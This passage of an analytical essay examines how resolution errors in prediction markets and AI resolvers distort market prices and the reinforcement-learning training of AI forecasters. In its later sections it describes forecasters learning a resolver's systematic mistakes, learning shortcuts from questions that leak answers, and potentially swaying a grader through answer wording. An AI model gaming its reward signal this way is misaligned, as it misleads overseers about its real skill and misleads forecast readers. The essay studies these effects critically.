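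Kota describes in detail four mistakes from the models' individual reasoning, all cases where the models ruled no and Kalshi had ruled yes. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The packet contained lists of hosts that didn't include him, so all three models ruled no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99, and the packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models had to answer yes or no and could not report insufficient evidence. Four hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but they resemble the failure on the sanctions list. If missing evidence usually produces a no, a forecaster will learn to give low probabilities to questions whose answers are hard to find online.

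### Errors that several AI resolvers share

Having several AI resolvers vote removes many errors, but mostly the random ones. Suppose three resolvers all fail on the same recognisable 2% of questions, and each also gets a random 5% of the others wrong. A single resolver then gets 6.9% of questions wrong, and a majority vote gets 2.7% wrong. Errors on the recognisable questions make up 29% of the single resolver's mistakes but 74% of the majority's. A forecaster trained on the majority vote therefore learns from more accurate rulings, but it can learn to predict a larger share of the errors that remain.

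In Kota's results, the three models' errors often overlapped. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. A majority vote of the three models was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent. In 114 of the vote's 203 errors, all three models agreed on the wrong answer. A system like Bosse and colleagues', which calls in a tiebreaker only after a disagreement, would not have reviewed any of those 114.

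Part of this overlap comes from the shared packets, because one misleading set of web pages can cause errors in all three models. A forecaster can't know in advance which pages the search will return, so some shared errors remain unpredictable. The models' stated confidence also helps identify shared errors. When the three agreed and their average confidence was at least about 91%, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time, and only 12 of the 114 unanimous errors fell in this group.

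AI models tested as judges in other tasks also make overlapping errors. Researchers often express the overlap as an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, Kota's three models count as about 1.4 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges counted as 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges counted as 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

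Using models from different developers makes shared errors somewhat less likely. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, three judges would count as about 1.5 independent votes if they came from the same family and 1.8 if they came from different ones. The errors of three agents running the same model, as in Bosse and colleagues' system, may be even more correlated.

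Greater accuracy doesn't make models' remaining mistakes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate pairs did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so these agreement rates don't carry over directly. For those questions, it matters only whether the models fail on the same ones, which Kota measured.

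A forecaster may share a resolver's errors even before it is trained on the resolver's rulings. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. If the forecaster and the resolver come from the same model family, they may misread the criteria in the same way, and the misreading will then improve the forecaster's score.

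Kota also tested whether discussion could correct shared errors. Each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer, but accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to persuasive wrong arguments. But the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the drop must have come from weaker answers before the discussion began, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of discussion.

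### Is there always a fact to get wrong?

Calling a ruling an error assumes that the question has a right answer independent of the ruling. A critic can reject this assumption where the resolver has discretion. Everyone may know the terms of the ferry crews' summer truce, but no amount of research will show whether it is "an agreement". On this view, the resolver creates the answer by deciding, so the ruling is the only sensible thing for a forecaster to predict.

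Kota uses a related distinction from research on group decisions, between tasks where someone can prove the correct answer and tasks that rest on judgment. Sports results mostly belong to the first kind and politically ambiguous questions to the second.

The critic's case is strongest for vague words. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Photographs showed what he was wearing, so there was nothing more to learn about the clothes. But even a vague word can be misapplied. A ruling of yes would have been wrong if he had worn only a T-shirt and shorts.

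A forecast of the ruling also leaves out things that readers want to know. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a full ferry agreement, a 20% chance of a summer truce and a 30% chance of neither. If the administrator is 75% likely to count a truce as an agreement, the question has a 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 65% chance of resolving yes. If a stricter administrator is only 10% likely to count it, the chance drops to 52%, although the outlook for the ferries is the same. The critic is right that neither administrator misses a fact about the word "agreement", but an islander would learn more from the three original probabilities than from either forecast.

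A forecasting platform could handle the vague word by asking what share of informed readers would call the truce an agreement, instead of relying on one administrator's ruling, which most of those readers might disagree with. Islam and colleagues treat ambiguous images similarly, averaging the probabilities from a group of classifiers instead of giving each image a single label.

The objection fails for plain mistakes, because a ruling can be wrong even if traders have to accept it as final. The sanctions office either added the five names or it didn't, and its list shows which, whatever an AI agent concluded from a web search. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a baseball market that paid out on the wrong team after an undisputed technical glitch. UMA promised refunds, which would make no sense if the payout had determined who won the game.

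If the source named in a question's criteria never publishes the required figure, the criteria support neither yes nor no. Unlike in the truce case, the resolver isn't free to choose between them and should annul the question, so either answer is a mistake.

The objection probably applies to fewer questions than the low accuracy in crypto suggests. Kota partly blames ambiguous criteria, but Kota's example is whether a token will reach a certain price by a certain date, which normally has a definite answer. Kota also notes that a price database would supply such answers directly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that UMA's own AI resolver was 99.3% accurate on markets about sports and asset prices, using direct data feeds for the prices. Many of the crypto errors in Kota's test were therefore probably mistakes caused by poor evidence. A forecaster trained only on the rulings cannot distinguish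 such mistakes from legitimate interpretations of vague words, and predicting either improves its score.

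## What prediction-market traders forecast when rulings are disputed

Prediction-market traders have the same incentive as an AI forecaster trained on rulings, except that they earn money instead of a score. A Yes contract pays $1 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. A trader who buys one at price c expects to gain r − c, where r is the ruling probability, regardless of the event's probability. Suppose the ferry question trades at 65 cents. A trader who thinks only about the ministry's notice, which has a 60% chance of appearing in time, will buy No at 35 cents and expect it to pay 40 cents on average. But the administrator has a 70% chance of ruling yes, so the No contract is worth 30 cents and the trader loses 5 cents per contract on average. Traders who have studied the administrator will buy Yes, pushing the price towards 70 cents.

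Polymarket is a good place to look for this behaviour, because its trades and its disputed rulings both leave public records on a blockchain.

### From proposal to vote

Polymarket's international platform, which carries the great majority of its trading, relies on UMA for its rulings. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructs the procedure from blockchain records and software documentation:

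1. When Polymarket creates a market, its software sends UMA's system a request for an answer. This often happens long before anyone could know the answer.
2. Somebody proposes an answer and backs it with a bond, a deposit that is at risk if the answer fails. The answer can be yes, no or an even split. A reply of "too early" leaves the market open.
3. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects, the proposed answer becomes the ruling.
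4. If somebody disputes the proposal, the market resets. The system opens a new request, and somebody has to propose an answer again.
5. If somebody disputes the new proposal as well, the holders of UMA's token vote on the answer.

The challenge period lasts several hours, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to a Barron's investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). Voters stake tokens, each worth one vote, and the losing side forfeits part of its stake to the winning side. Trading continues during the debate and the vote. Polymarket can also publish clarifications of a market's rules, but these should not change the basic intent of the question.

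Disputes are uncommon. Nechepurenko's records cover 185,550 questions and contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one for every hundred proposals. They also contain 1,549 official clarifications, about one for every 120 questions. Many disputes have nothing to do with the meaning of the rules. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in historical data from Polymarket and UMA that more than half of disputes concerned proposals made before the specified resolution time. For example, someone might propose "no" on 20 June for a question that runs until 1 July. After a reset, the median delay before the next proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the software version.

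Votes are rarer than disputes. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had led to a vote in the previous twelve months. Suppose r and p differ by 50 percentage points in all of those markets and are equal in all the others. A forecaster who predicts rulings instead of events would then improve its average Brier score by 0.0021 × 0.25, or about 0.0005, roughly a thirtieth of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the test by Bosse and colleagues. The estimate leaves out an unknown number of wrong proposals that nobody challenged.

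A count of markets also understates the money involved. The vote on Zelenskyy's suit settled a market with $237 million in trading volume, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Votes are becoming more frequent as the platform grows. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

### Voters with bets of their own

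Anyone can buy UMA tokens, including people who have bet on the disputed market. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) used blockchain data to link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. They found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Chepkova (2026) summarises these figures in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

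Devor found conflicts of interest far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket votes from a four-month period, 36 (72%) included voters with active bets on the market they were judging. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 83%, so chance alone can't explain the difference from the Journal's one in five. The two investigations probably differed in how they matched wallets to accounts or in which disputes they counted.

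In all 36 cases the voters with bets voted for the side they had bet on. That is consistent with bias, but also with honest voting, because a person who believes the answer is yes will tend both to buy Yes and to vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any result. A prominent voter known as Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he held positions. According to Chepkova, Scout argued that the only alternative was voters who didn't understand the questions.

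Voters in a Polymarket dispute lose money if they vote against the majority. Polymarket's defence is that they lose money if they vote against a verifiable outcome, but the majority may not vote for that outcome. A voter who is certain that the right answer is no, but expects most of the tokens to go to yes, expects to lose part of the stake by voting no and to earn a share of what the other side forfeits by voting yes. Traders are then forecasting how the voters will vote, and each voter is forecasting the other voters. This works well if everybody expects an honest vote, since the truth is the obvious thing to agree on, but less well if everybody is trying to predict how a few large token holders will vote.

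It also makes a lopsided vote weaker evidence than it appears. In June 2026, 99% of the voting power backed Yes on the disputed "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. The losing bettors told Ynet that the rules required public announcements by both countries and that the United States had never made one. Voters may have widely agreed on what the rules meant, or they may have seen which side was winning and joined it.

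Traders watch the vote closely, as a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows. About $12 million of contracts depended on the answer. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On the evening of 29 March the price of Yes began to climb, and it eventually reached 96.5%. Devor found no fresh news to explain the rise. It apparently happened because a voter with about a tenth of the voting power had announced a Yes vote on Discord, where voters debate. Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price reversed, and the market resolved No.

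### Three disputed markets

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a large stock of bitcoin. Polymarket traders could bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the day after the deadline, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, its first sale since 2022.

The dispute was about the criteria. Traders who held Yes argued that the date of the sale should decide the outcome. Polymarket disagreed in a published clarification, which stated that neither the company, nor blockchain data, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the period, and that later confirmation did not qualify. Two proposals to resolve the market No drew challenges, and the question went to a vote. While the vote was pending, The Defiant reported a price of 12 cents for Yes and 89 cents for No. The market resolved No, and one trader lost $500,000,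 according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

By the time Yes traded at 12 cents, the filing was public, so the probability that the sale had happened was close to 100%. The price can only have been a forecast of the ruling. It was a good one, with a Brier score of 0.12² = 0.014. As a forecast of whether the sale took place, 12% scores 0.88² = 0.77, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A careful trader could have seen in May that a company selling in the last days of a month might not disclose the sale until the next one. It was harder to foresee whether late disclosure would disqualify the sale, since the clarification came only after the deadline.

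In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed resolving the market to Yes, someone else challenged the proposal, and UMA's final ruling was Yes. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed and that the market was not yet ready to resolve, so on their account the ruling was a plain mistake rather than a disputed reading of the criteria.

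They use the case to explain how such a mistake can be profitable. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer cost almost nothing, so anyone who can swing the vote can buy them and collect a full dollar on each. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents, a million Yes contracts cost $50,000 and pay $1 million if the ruling is yes. Leaving aside the cost of the voting tokens, the scheme is profitable on average if it has more than a 5% chance of working. By Devor's figures, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026. A wrong vote should reduce their value, which deters large holders, but Liu and colleagues point out that this loss is unrelated to what a voter can gain from a particular market. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit filed that year alleges the process is open to manipulation.

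The wrong ruling doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the minerals vote, but for a forecaster, the cause of the ruling matters less than whether that cause was visible in advance. Someone who followed the negotiations closely would have had good reason to bet on No as the deadline approached. To foresee the Yes ruling, they would have needed to know who held the tokens and how those holders meant to vote, which they couldn't have learned by reading about the talks.

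In 2026, a less experienced trader, Garrick Wilhelm of British Columbia, was similarly surprised. He bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire because he thought Hezbollah would never agree to one. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government. According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, 87% of the UMA vote was in favor of counting this as the ceasefire. Wilhelm had considered Hezbollah's intentions, but the outcome of his bet depended on whether voters would accept a deal with a different party.

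In the third case, traders seem to have forecast the ruling correctly. A contract asked whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. Its criteria were much broader than the invasion its headline suggests. Accrue's *US forces enter Iran by April 30?* reproduces the criteria, which covered any active US military personnel who deliberately entered Iranian land for operational purposes, including humanitarian ones. They included special forces but excluded pilots who had been shot down. On 3 April, US special forces went in to rescue a crew member of a downed F-15 fighter. Somebody proposed Yes, somebody else disputed it, and the market resolved Yes on 9 April.

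*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) presents this as a market in which traders misjudged how the criteria would be applied. The paper's daily average prices fall from 26 cents on 3 April to 1.5 cents on 5 April and 0.1 cents on the day of the Yes ruling. But in *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, Fi, an AI assistant on a trading forum, gave the price of Yes on 5 April as 99.9%. Fi warns that it makes mistakes, so its post alone would be weak evidence. However, the two sets of figures agree if the paper's prices are for the No contract, since No at 1.5 cents means Yes at about 98.5 cents.

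On that reading, the price of Yes rose from about 54% in late March to 74% on the day of the rescue and 98.5% two days later. Traders had read the criteria and saw that a rescue team qualified. The gap in this market was between the headline and the criteria. The forecast was right about both the criteria and the ruling, but a newspaper reader who took 98.5% as the chance of a ground invasion would have been badly misled.

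### Similar contracts at different prices

Polymarket also offered versions of the Strategy contract with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December. The sale of 32 bitcoins in late May satisfied both, and they resolved yes without a dispute while the May contract was still trading at 12 cents. Each Yes share in the June contract paid a dollar. The 88-cent difference arose because the May contract's deadline fell between the sale and its disclosure.

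Differences in wording can also make contracts on the same event resolve differently. In January 2026, a US military operation captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists eleven related Polymarket contracts. Seven resolved yes, and the other four resolved no because they had an earlier deadline or a stricter criterion. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so prices for the same number of degrees should differ even if both platforms resolve every contract correctly.

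Two platforms can rule differently on the same facts. After the February 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi declared rapper Cardi B's cameo ambiguous while Polymarket paid out on it, according to an Associated Press story listed on Fortune's *Polymarket* page.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, looked for price gaps on a larger scale by matching contracts from ten platforms, covering more than 100,000 events between 2018 and 2025. They found that about 6% of events appeared on more than one platform at once. Even where they judged two contracts equivalent, the prices differed by 2–4% on average after trading costs.

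Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps to the difficulty of trading across platforms, so the gaps may not show how differently traders expect two resolvers to behave. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents on one platform and No costs 37 cents on another. Buying both costs 97 cents and should return a dollar whatever happens, but the trader has to leave the money on both platforms until the contracts resolve. Few people will do that for 3 cents, so the gap can persist even if everybody agrees about the event.

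Their model assumes that each contract resolves according to its stated rules, but a trader can't be sure of that. A trader who holds yes on the first platform and no on the second will lose both bets if the first rules no and the second rules yes. A 3% chance of this is enough to cancel the expected profit, unless the platforms might also disagree the other way, in which case both bets would win. The gap could therefore come from tied-up money, doubts about the rulings, or both. This means the average gap of 2–4% doesn't measure the doubts about rulings, but it does show that a difference of a few cents between platforms is normal. The 88-cent difference between the two Strategy contracts is far too large to explain this way.

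### What a price can't separate

Before an event is settled, a market price combines traders' beliefs about the event with their beliefs about the ruling. A reader who doesn't know the resolver's error rates can't recover the event's probability from the price. A model trained to match market prices would learn only the combined figure.

Researchers who study insider trading face the same difficulty when they try to tell whether a price moved because somebody knew about the event in advance. Nechepurenko compares three approaches to detecting insider trading and notes that none of them deals with uncertainty about the resolution criteria. On UMA markets, traders can also have inside knowledge of the ruling. A large token holder who trades on that knowledge moves the price in the same way as a soldier who trades on secret plans they have seen.

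Traders' beliefs about the event and about the ruling differ most clearly when the event is already public, as with Strategy's filing. Even then, the price doesn't exactly match the probability of a Yes ruling. Nechepurenko lists other reasons a price can differ from the eventual payout, including fees, out-of-date offers and the cost of having money locked up. For example, Polymarket marked a contract on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran by 7 April 2026 as disputed because Iran was still restricting shipping and missile attacks continued. Holders of Yes had to wait for their money, as Salina Post (2026) reported. If such a contract trades at 97 cents, the missing 3 cents may reflect doubt about the vote or impatience. Fees, out-of-date offers and delays have too small an effect to explain a Yes price of 12 cents after Strategy had confirmed the sale.

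A trader's profits also reflect both knowledge of events and knowledge of rulings. Nechepurenko describes a test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. The test keeps the markets, sizes and timing of each account's trades but randomises 10,000 times whether the account bought or sold. An account counts as skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of these random versions. About 3% of accounts passed, and 44% of those that passed on one set of events passed again on another, far more than luck would produce. But profit depends on rulings, so the test measures skill at predicting rulings. The distinction hardly matters in most markets, because they never reach a vote. In disputed markets, a trader who knew how the ten largest wallets usually vote could make money without knowing more about the events than the public.

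## How resolver errors enter the training of AI forecasters

A language model that misjudges how its training questions resolved gets lower rewards, much as a trader who misjudges how a market will resolve loses money. The training program then changes the model until it does better. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe such a program in enough detail to trace how a resolver's mistake affects the model. Their later comparison of five scoring rules uses the same procedure.

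### One training loop from news to reward

The procedure has six steps:

1. Turtel and colleagues collect English-language news articles and choose a cutoff date. The forecaster sees only articles published by that date.
2. From those articles, an automated pipeline writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled after the cutoff.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looks through later news and archives and rules yes or no. It never sees the forecasts, and its own weights stay frozen.
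4. The pipeline discards questions that Gemini cannot resolve with high confidence.
5. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, reads the question and the earlier news and writes four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
6. The log score against Gemini's ruling gives each chain its reward, and training reinforces the chains that beat the group's average.

The model trains on each of the 5,120 questions once, in 160 steps of 32 questions. Memorising individual rulings therefore doesn't help it, but it can learn patterns that recur across questions.

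Such patterns can arise at several points. If a question written in step 2 asks whether a company will "launch" a service, Gemini has to determine in step 3 whether a small trial counts, and it may give the same answer every time. If later news doesn't mention an event, Gemini may resolve the question as "no", as other AI resolvers have done. Turtel and colleagues also date each outcome by the earliest source that supports it, so an event that happened before a deadline but was reported after it could count as late.

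The confidence filter in step 4 probably removes many wrong rulings, since the models in Kota's test were much more accurate when they agreed with high confidence. But a filter can bias the forecaster's probabilities even if every remaining ruling is correct. Suppose 30% of the events happen, and Gemini is confident about 90% of those, because articles confirm them, but about only 60% of the others, because few articles report that an event didn't happen. Out of 100 questions, the pipeline would keep 27 that resolve yes and 42 that resolve no, raising the share of yes resolutions from 30% to 39%. A forecaster trained on these questions would learn to give probabilities that are too high for unfiltered questions. If Gemini treated a lack of coverage as firm evidence of a no, the bias would go the other way.

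In step 6, the ruling determines which reasoning the training program reinforces. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the four chains end in forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The table shows each chain's reward minus the average reward, under a yes ruling and under a no ruling. The last two columns show the expected value of that difference, first with an accurate resolver and then with one that has a false-yes rate of 10%. These errors raise the probability of a yes ruling from 10% to 19%.

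| Forecast | If the ruling is yes | If the ruling is no | Expected, accurate resolver | Expected, 10% false-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.04 | +0.17 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| 10% | −0.35 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| 20% | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 40% | +1.04 | −0.29 | −0.16 | −0.04 |

When the rulings are accurate, training favours the chain that ends in 10%, which is the event probability. When they include the false yeses, training favours the chain that ends in 20%, which is closest to the ruling probability, and weakens the chain that ends in 5%.

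### Does a blind resolver only add noise?

Turtel and colleagues accept that Gemini will make mistakes. They argue that because Gemini never sees the forecasts, "resolution errors introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". An endogenous reward is one the forecaster can influence by what it writes. They are thinking of AI judges that read and grade a model's answer, which can pass the judge's biases on to the model.

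The argument is right that the forecaster can't influence Gemini's ruling on a question with confident language or a long explanation, because the ruling stays the same whatever the forecaster writes.

But calling the errors noise suggests that they cancel out on average, and keeping the forecasts from Gemini doesn't ensure that. Let x stand for everything the forecaster sees before it answers. Hiding the forecasts ensures only that, given x, the ruling Z doesn't depend on the forecast. The errors cancel only if the ruling probability r equals the event probability p for every x. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high isn't affected by the weather forecast, but a forecaster scored against it will learn to add two degrees.

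Turtel and colleagues also point out that the resolver has later evidence that the forecaster lacks, so the reward contains new information about the world. This evidence should make the rulings more accurate, but the remaining errors can still be predictable, because a ruling also depends on the wording of the question, which the forecaster can read. Freezing Gemini may make its tendencies easier to learn, since they stay the same throughout training.

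*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic graders, calls an error random if it depends on neither the question nor the response once the correct grade is known. It calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format, and notes that a model can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors. Gemini's errors may depend on the question but not on the response, in which case they fit neither definition. A forecaster cannot trigger these errors, but it can still gain by predicting them.

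A similar defence is that wrong rulings are like typos. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and training sometimes penalises a sensible prediction because the writer mistyped. The models still learn to write well because each update is small, developers make the updates smaller as training goes on, and the effects of random slips average out. On this view, a forecaster should also learn well despite an occasional wrong ruling.

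The comparison holds for random slips. But some misspellings are common, and a model trained on web text has to give "definately" some probability, especially after other misspellings. This is correct, because the model's task is to predict text, mistakes included. A forecaster that learns a resolver's common mistakes also gets better at the task it is rewarded for, but its readers wanted to know about the events. Smaller updates reduce how far the forecasts scatter around the ruling probability, but they don't move the forecasts towards the event probability.

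A forecaster that looked only at questions about notices in a government register would need just a handful of rulings to learn that the resolver never finds them. Only an experiment can show whether a language model would learn this from 100 such questions scattered among 5,000.

### Improvement on questions with a different resolver

If the model had mainly learned to predict how Gemini resolves questions, it should have improved much more on questions that Gemini resolved than on others. Turtel and colleagues tested it on 500 new questions from their own pipeline and on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often questions given those probabilities resolved yes.

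| Test questions | Brier score before training | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from the pipeline | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |

The Brier score improved by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions and by 0.045 on the pipeline's own questions. The difference of 0.023 could be chance, since it is about one and a half standard errors if the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Still, a model that had mostly learned how Gemini resolves questions would have improved more on the pipeline's questions.

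A second result is consistent with this. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from a similar automated pipeline. Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament, using a version of the log score in which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, or by about 0.05 nats per question. Always answering 18.8%, the share of yes rulings in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3, so the model's forecasts already drew on much more than the usual share of yes rulings before this training.

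These results make it unlikely that such training teaches mostly resolver-specific habits, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it also teaches some. Before training, the model in *Future-as-Label* scored about as badly as a forecaster who always answers 50%. Turtel and colleagues later used the same procedure to build a larger dataset, in which 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. Always answering 28.5% on those questions would have scored 0.204. If the earlier pipeline questions were similar, the trained model's 0.198 was only slightly better than that, so much of the gain may have come from learning that most questions resolve no. Questions on Metaculus also tend to resolve no, so a model that had learned from Gemini's missed events to lean too far towards no could still have improved on both sets.

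A modest bias would also barely change an average score. Suppose Gemini missed one event in ten on every topic and the forecaster learned this perfectly. The forecaster would give 27% to an event with a 30% chance, which would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.0009. The gain on Metaculus was about 75 times as large. Even if a forecaster had learned to enter 10% instead of 90% on one question in twenty, its average score would be only 0.032 worse, less than half the gain.

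The two test sets also contain different kinds of questions. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions concern better-known events with more news coverage. Gemini would probably make few mistakes when resolving questions about such events, so the forecaster would have little occasion to apply whatever it had learned about Gemini's mistakes. To isolate the resolver's influence, researchers would have to vary the rulings and keep the questions the same.

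### Other sources of training answers

Training sets often take their answers from Polymarket, including its disputed rulings. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, an ensemble of seven of the trained model's predictions had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market's own prices. Because the test questions came from the same platform as the original training questions, learning a habit of Polymarket's resolvers would have improved the model's scores in both training and testing.

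Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet on 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model forecast each event on almost four different dates on average. This teaches it how a forecast should change as news arrives, but it also means that a wrong ruling enters the reward for each of those dates. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several options, which runs from 0 to 2, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events from the same training environment. Most of the improvement carried over to FutureX, a separate benchmark, where the score went from 0.612 to 0.528. The improvement in *Future-as-Label* also mostly carried over.

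The comparison of five scoring rules has no such check, because the same procedure resolved its training and test questions. Turtel and colleagues distinguish their work from research on reward models by saying that their rewards are "not learned proxies". That is true of the scoring formulas, which are fixed, but the yes or no that goes into each formula comes from a resolver.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) creates questions from news articles that already contain the answers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read each article, wrote up to three questions that the article answered, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, and copied a short answer from the text. A second model rejected 60% of these questions, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Further filters reduced about 745,000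 candidates to 52,183. Another model, given the articles, gave the recorded answer to 95% of the final questions.

This method avoids the search for obscure evidence that causes trouble for other AI resolvers. But it passes on the newspaper's mistakes and delays, and events that no newspaper covers never become questions. The forecaster answers in words and states its confidence, so a small model, Qwen3-4B, grades whether the answer matches the recorded one. The forecaster could in principle influence its own reward by how it words an answer, for instance by giving only a surname that two candidates share. In manual checks, the grading was accurate in at least 95% of cases.

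An experiment by Chandak and colleagues shows that training can teach a forecaster to rely on flaws in its questions, even though the patterns it learns are useless elsewhere. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on questions after the researchers removed these leaks made it better. They suggest that the first model had learned shortcuts. Leaked answers are usually correct, so this isn't an example of learning a resolver's errors. The researchers also tested the final model on questions from newspapers that had supplied none of its training questions, to check that it hadn't merely learned the biases of particular sources.

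*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less room for interpretation. Its system collects questions from 72 websites every day and fetches the results the next evening, using a resolver written for each source. It leaves out a question if the website hasn't published the result or the resolver can't match the result to the question. One example asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A program that reads a number from a table doesn't have to interpret anything, but if it reads the wrong column, it can repeat the same mistake every day.

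Han and colleagues remove the background descriptions from the questions before the forecaster sees them. If a removed description named the weather station that counts, the forecaster could learn which station it was only from past results. Learning how the resolver works would then bring its forecasts closer to the event that the question writer meant. Researchers can't tell from a training score whether a forecaster has learned something useful like this or has learned the resolver's mistakes.

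In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models to match the current market prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions instead of the rulings on them. Levy argues that single outcomes are too random to learn from efficiently. For example, a forecaster who gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six is right, but whenever a six comes up, a forecaster who said 100% gets a better reward than the first.

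A market price is also less affected by a resolver's one-off mistakes, because traders set it before those mistakes happen. But it reflects the rulings traders expect, including mistaken ones. On 1 June 2026, a model trained to match the price of the Strategy contract would have learned to give about 12% to a sale that the company had already confirmed. Levy measured success by how closely the models matched market prices, so this error would have counted as a good forecast.

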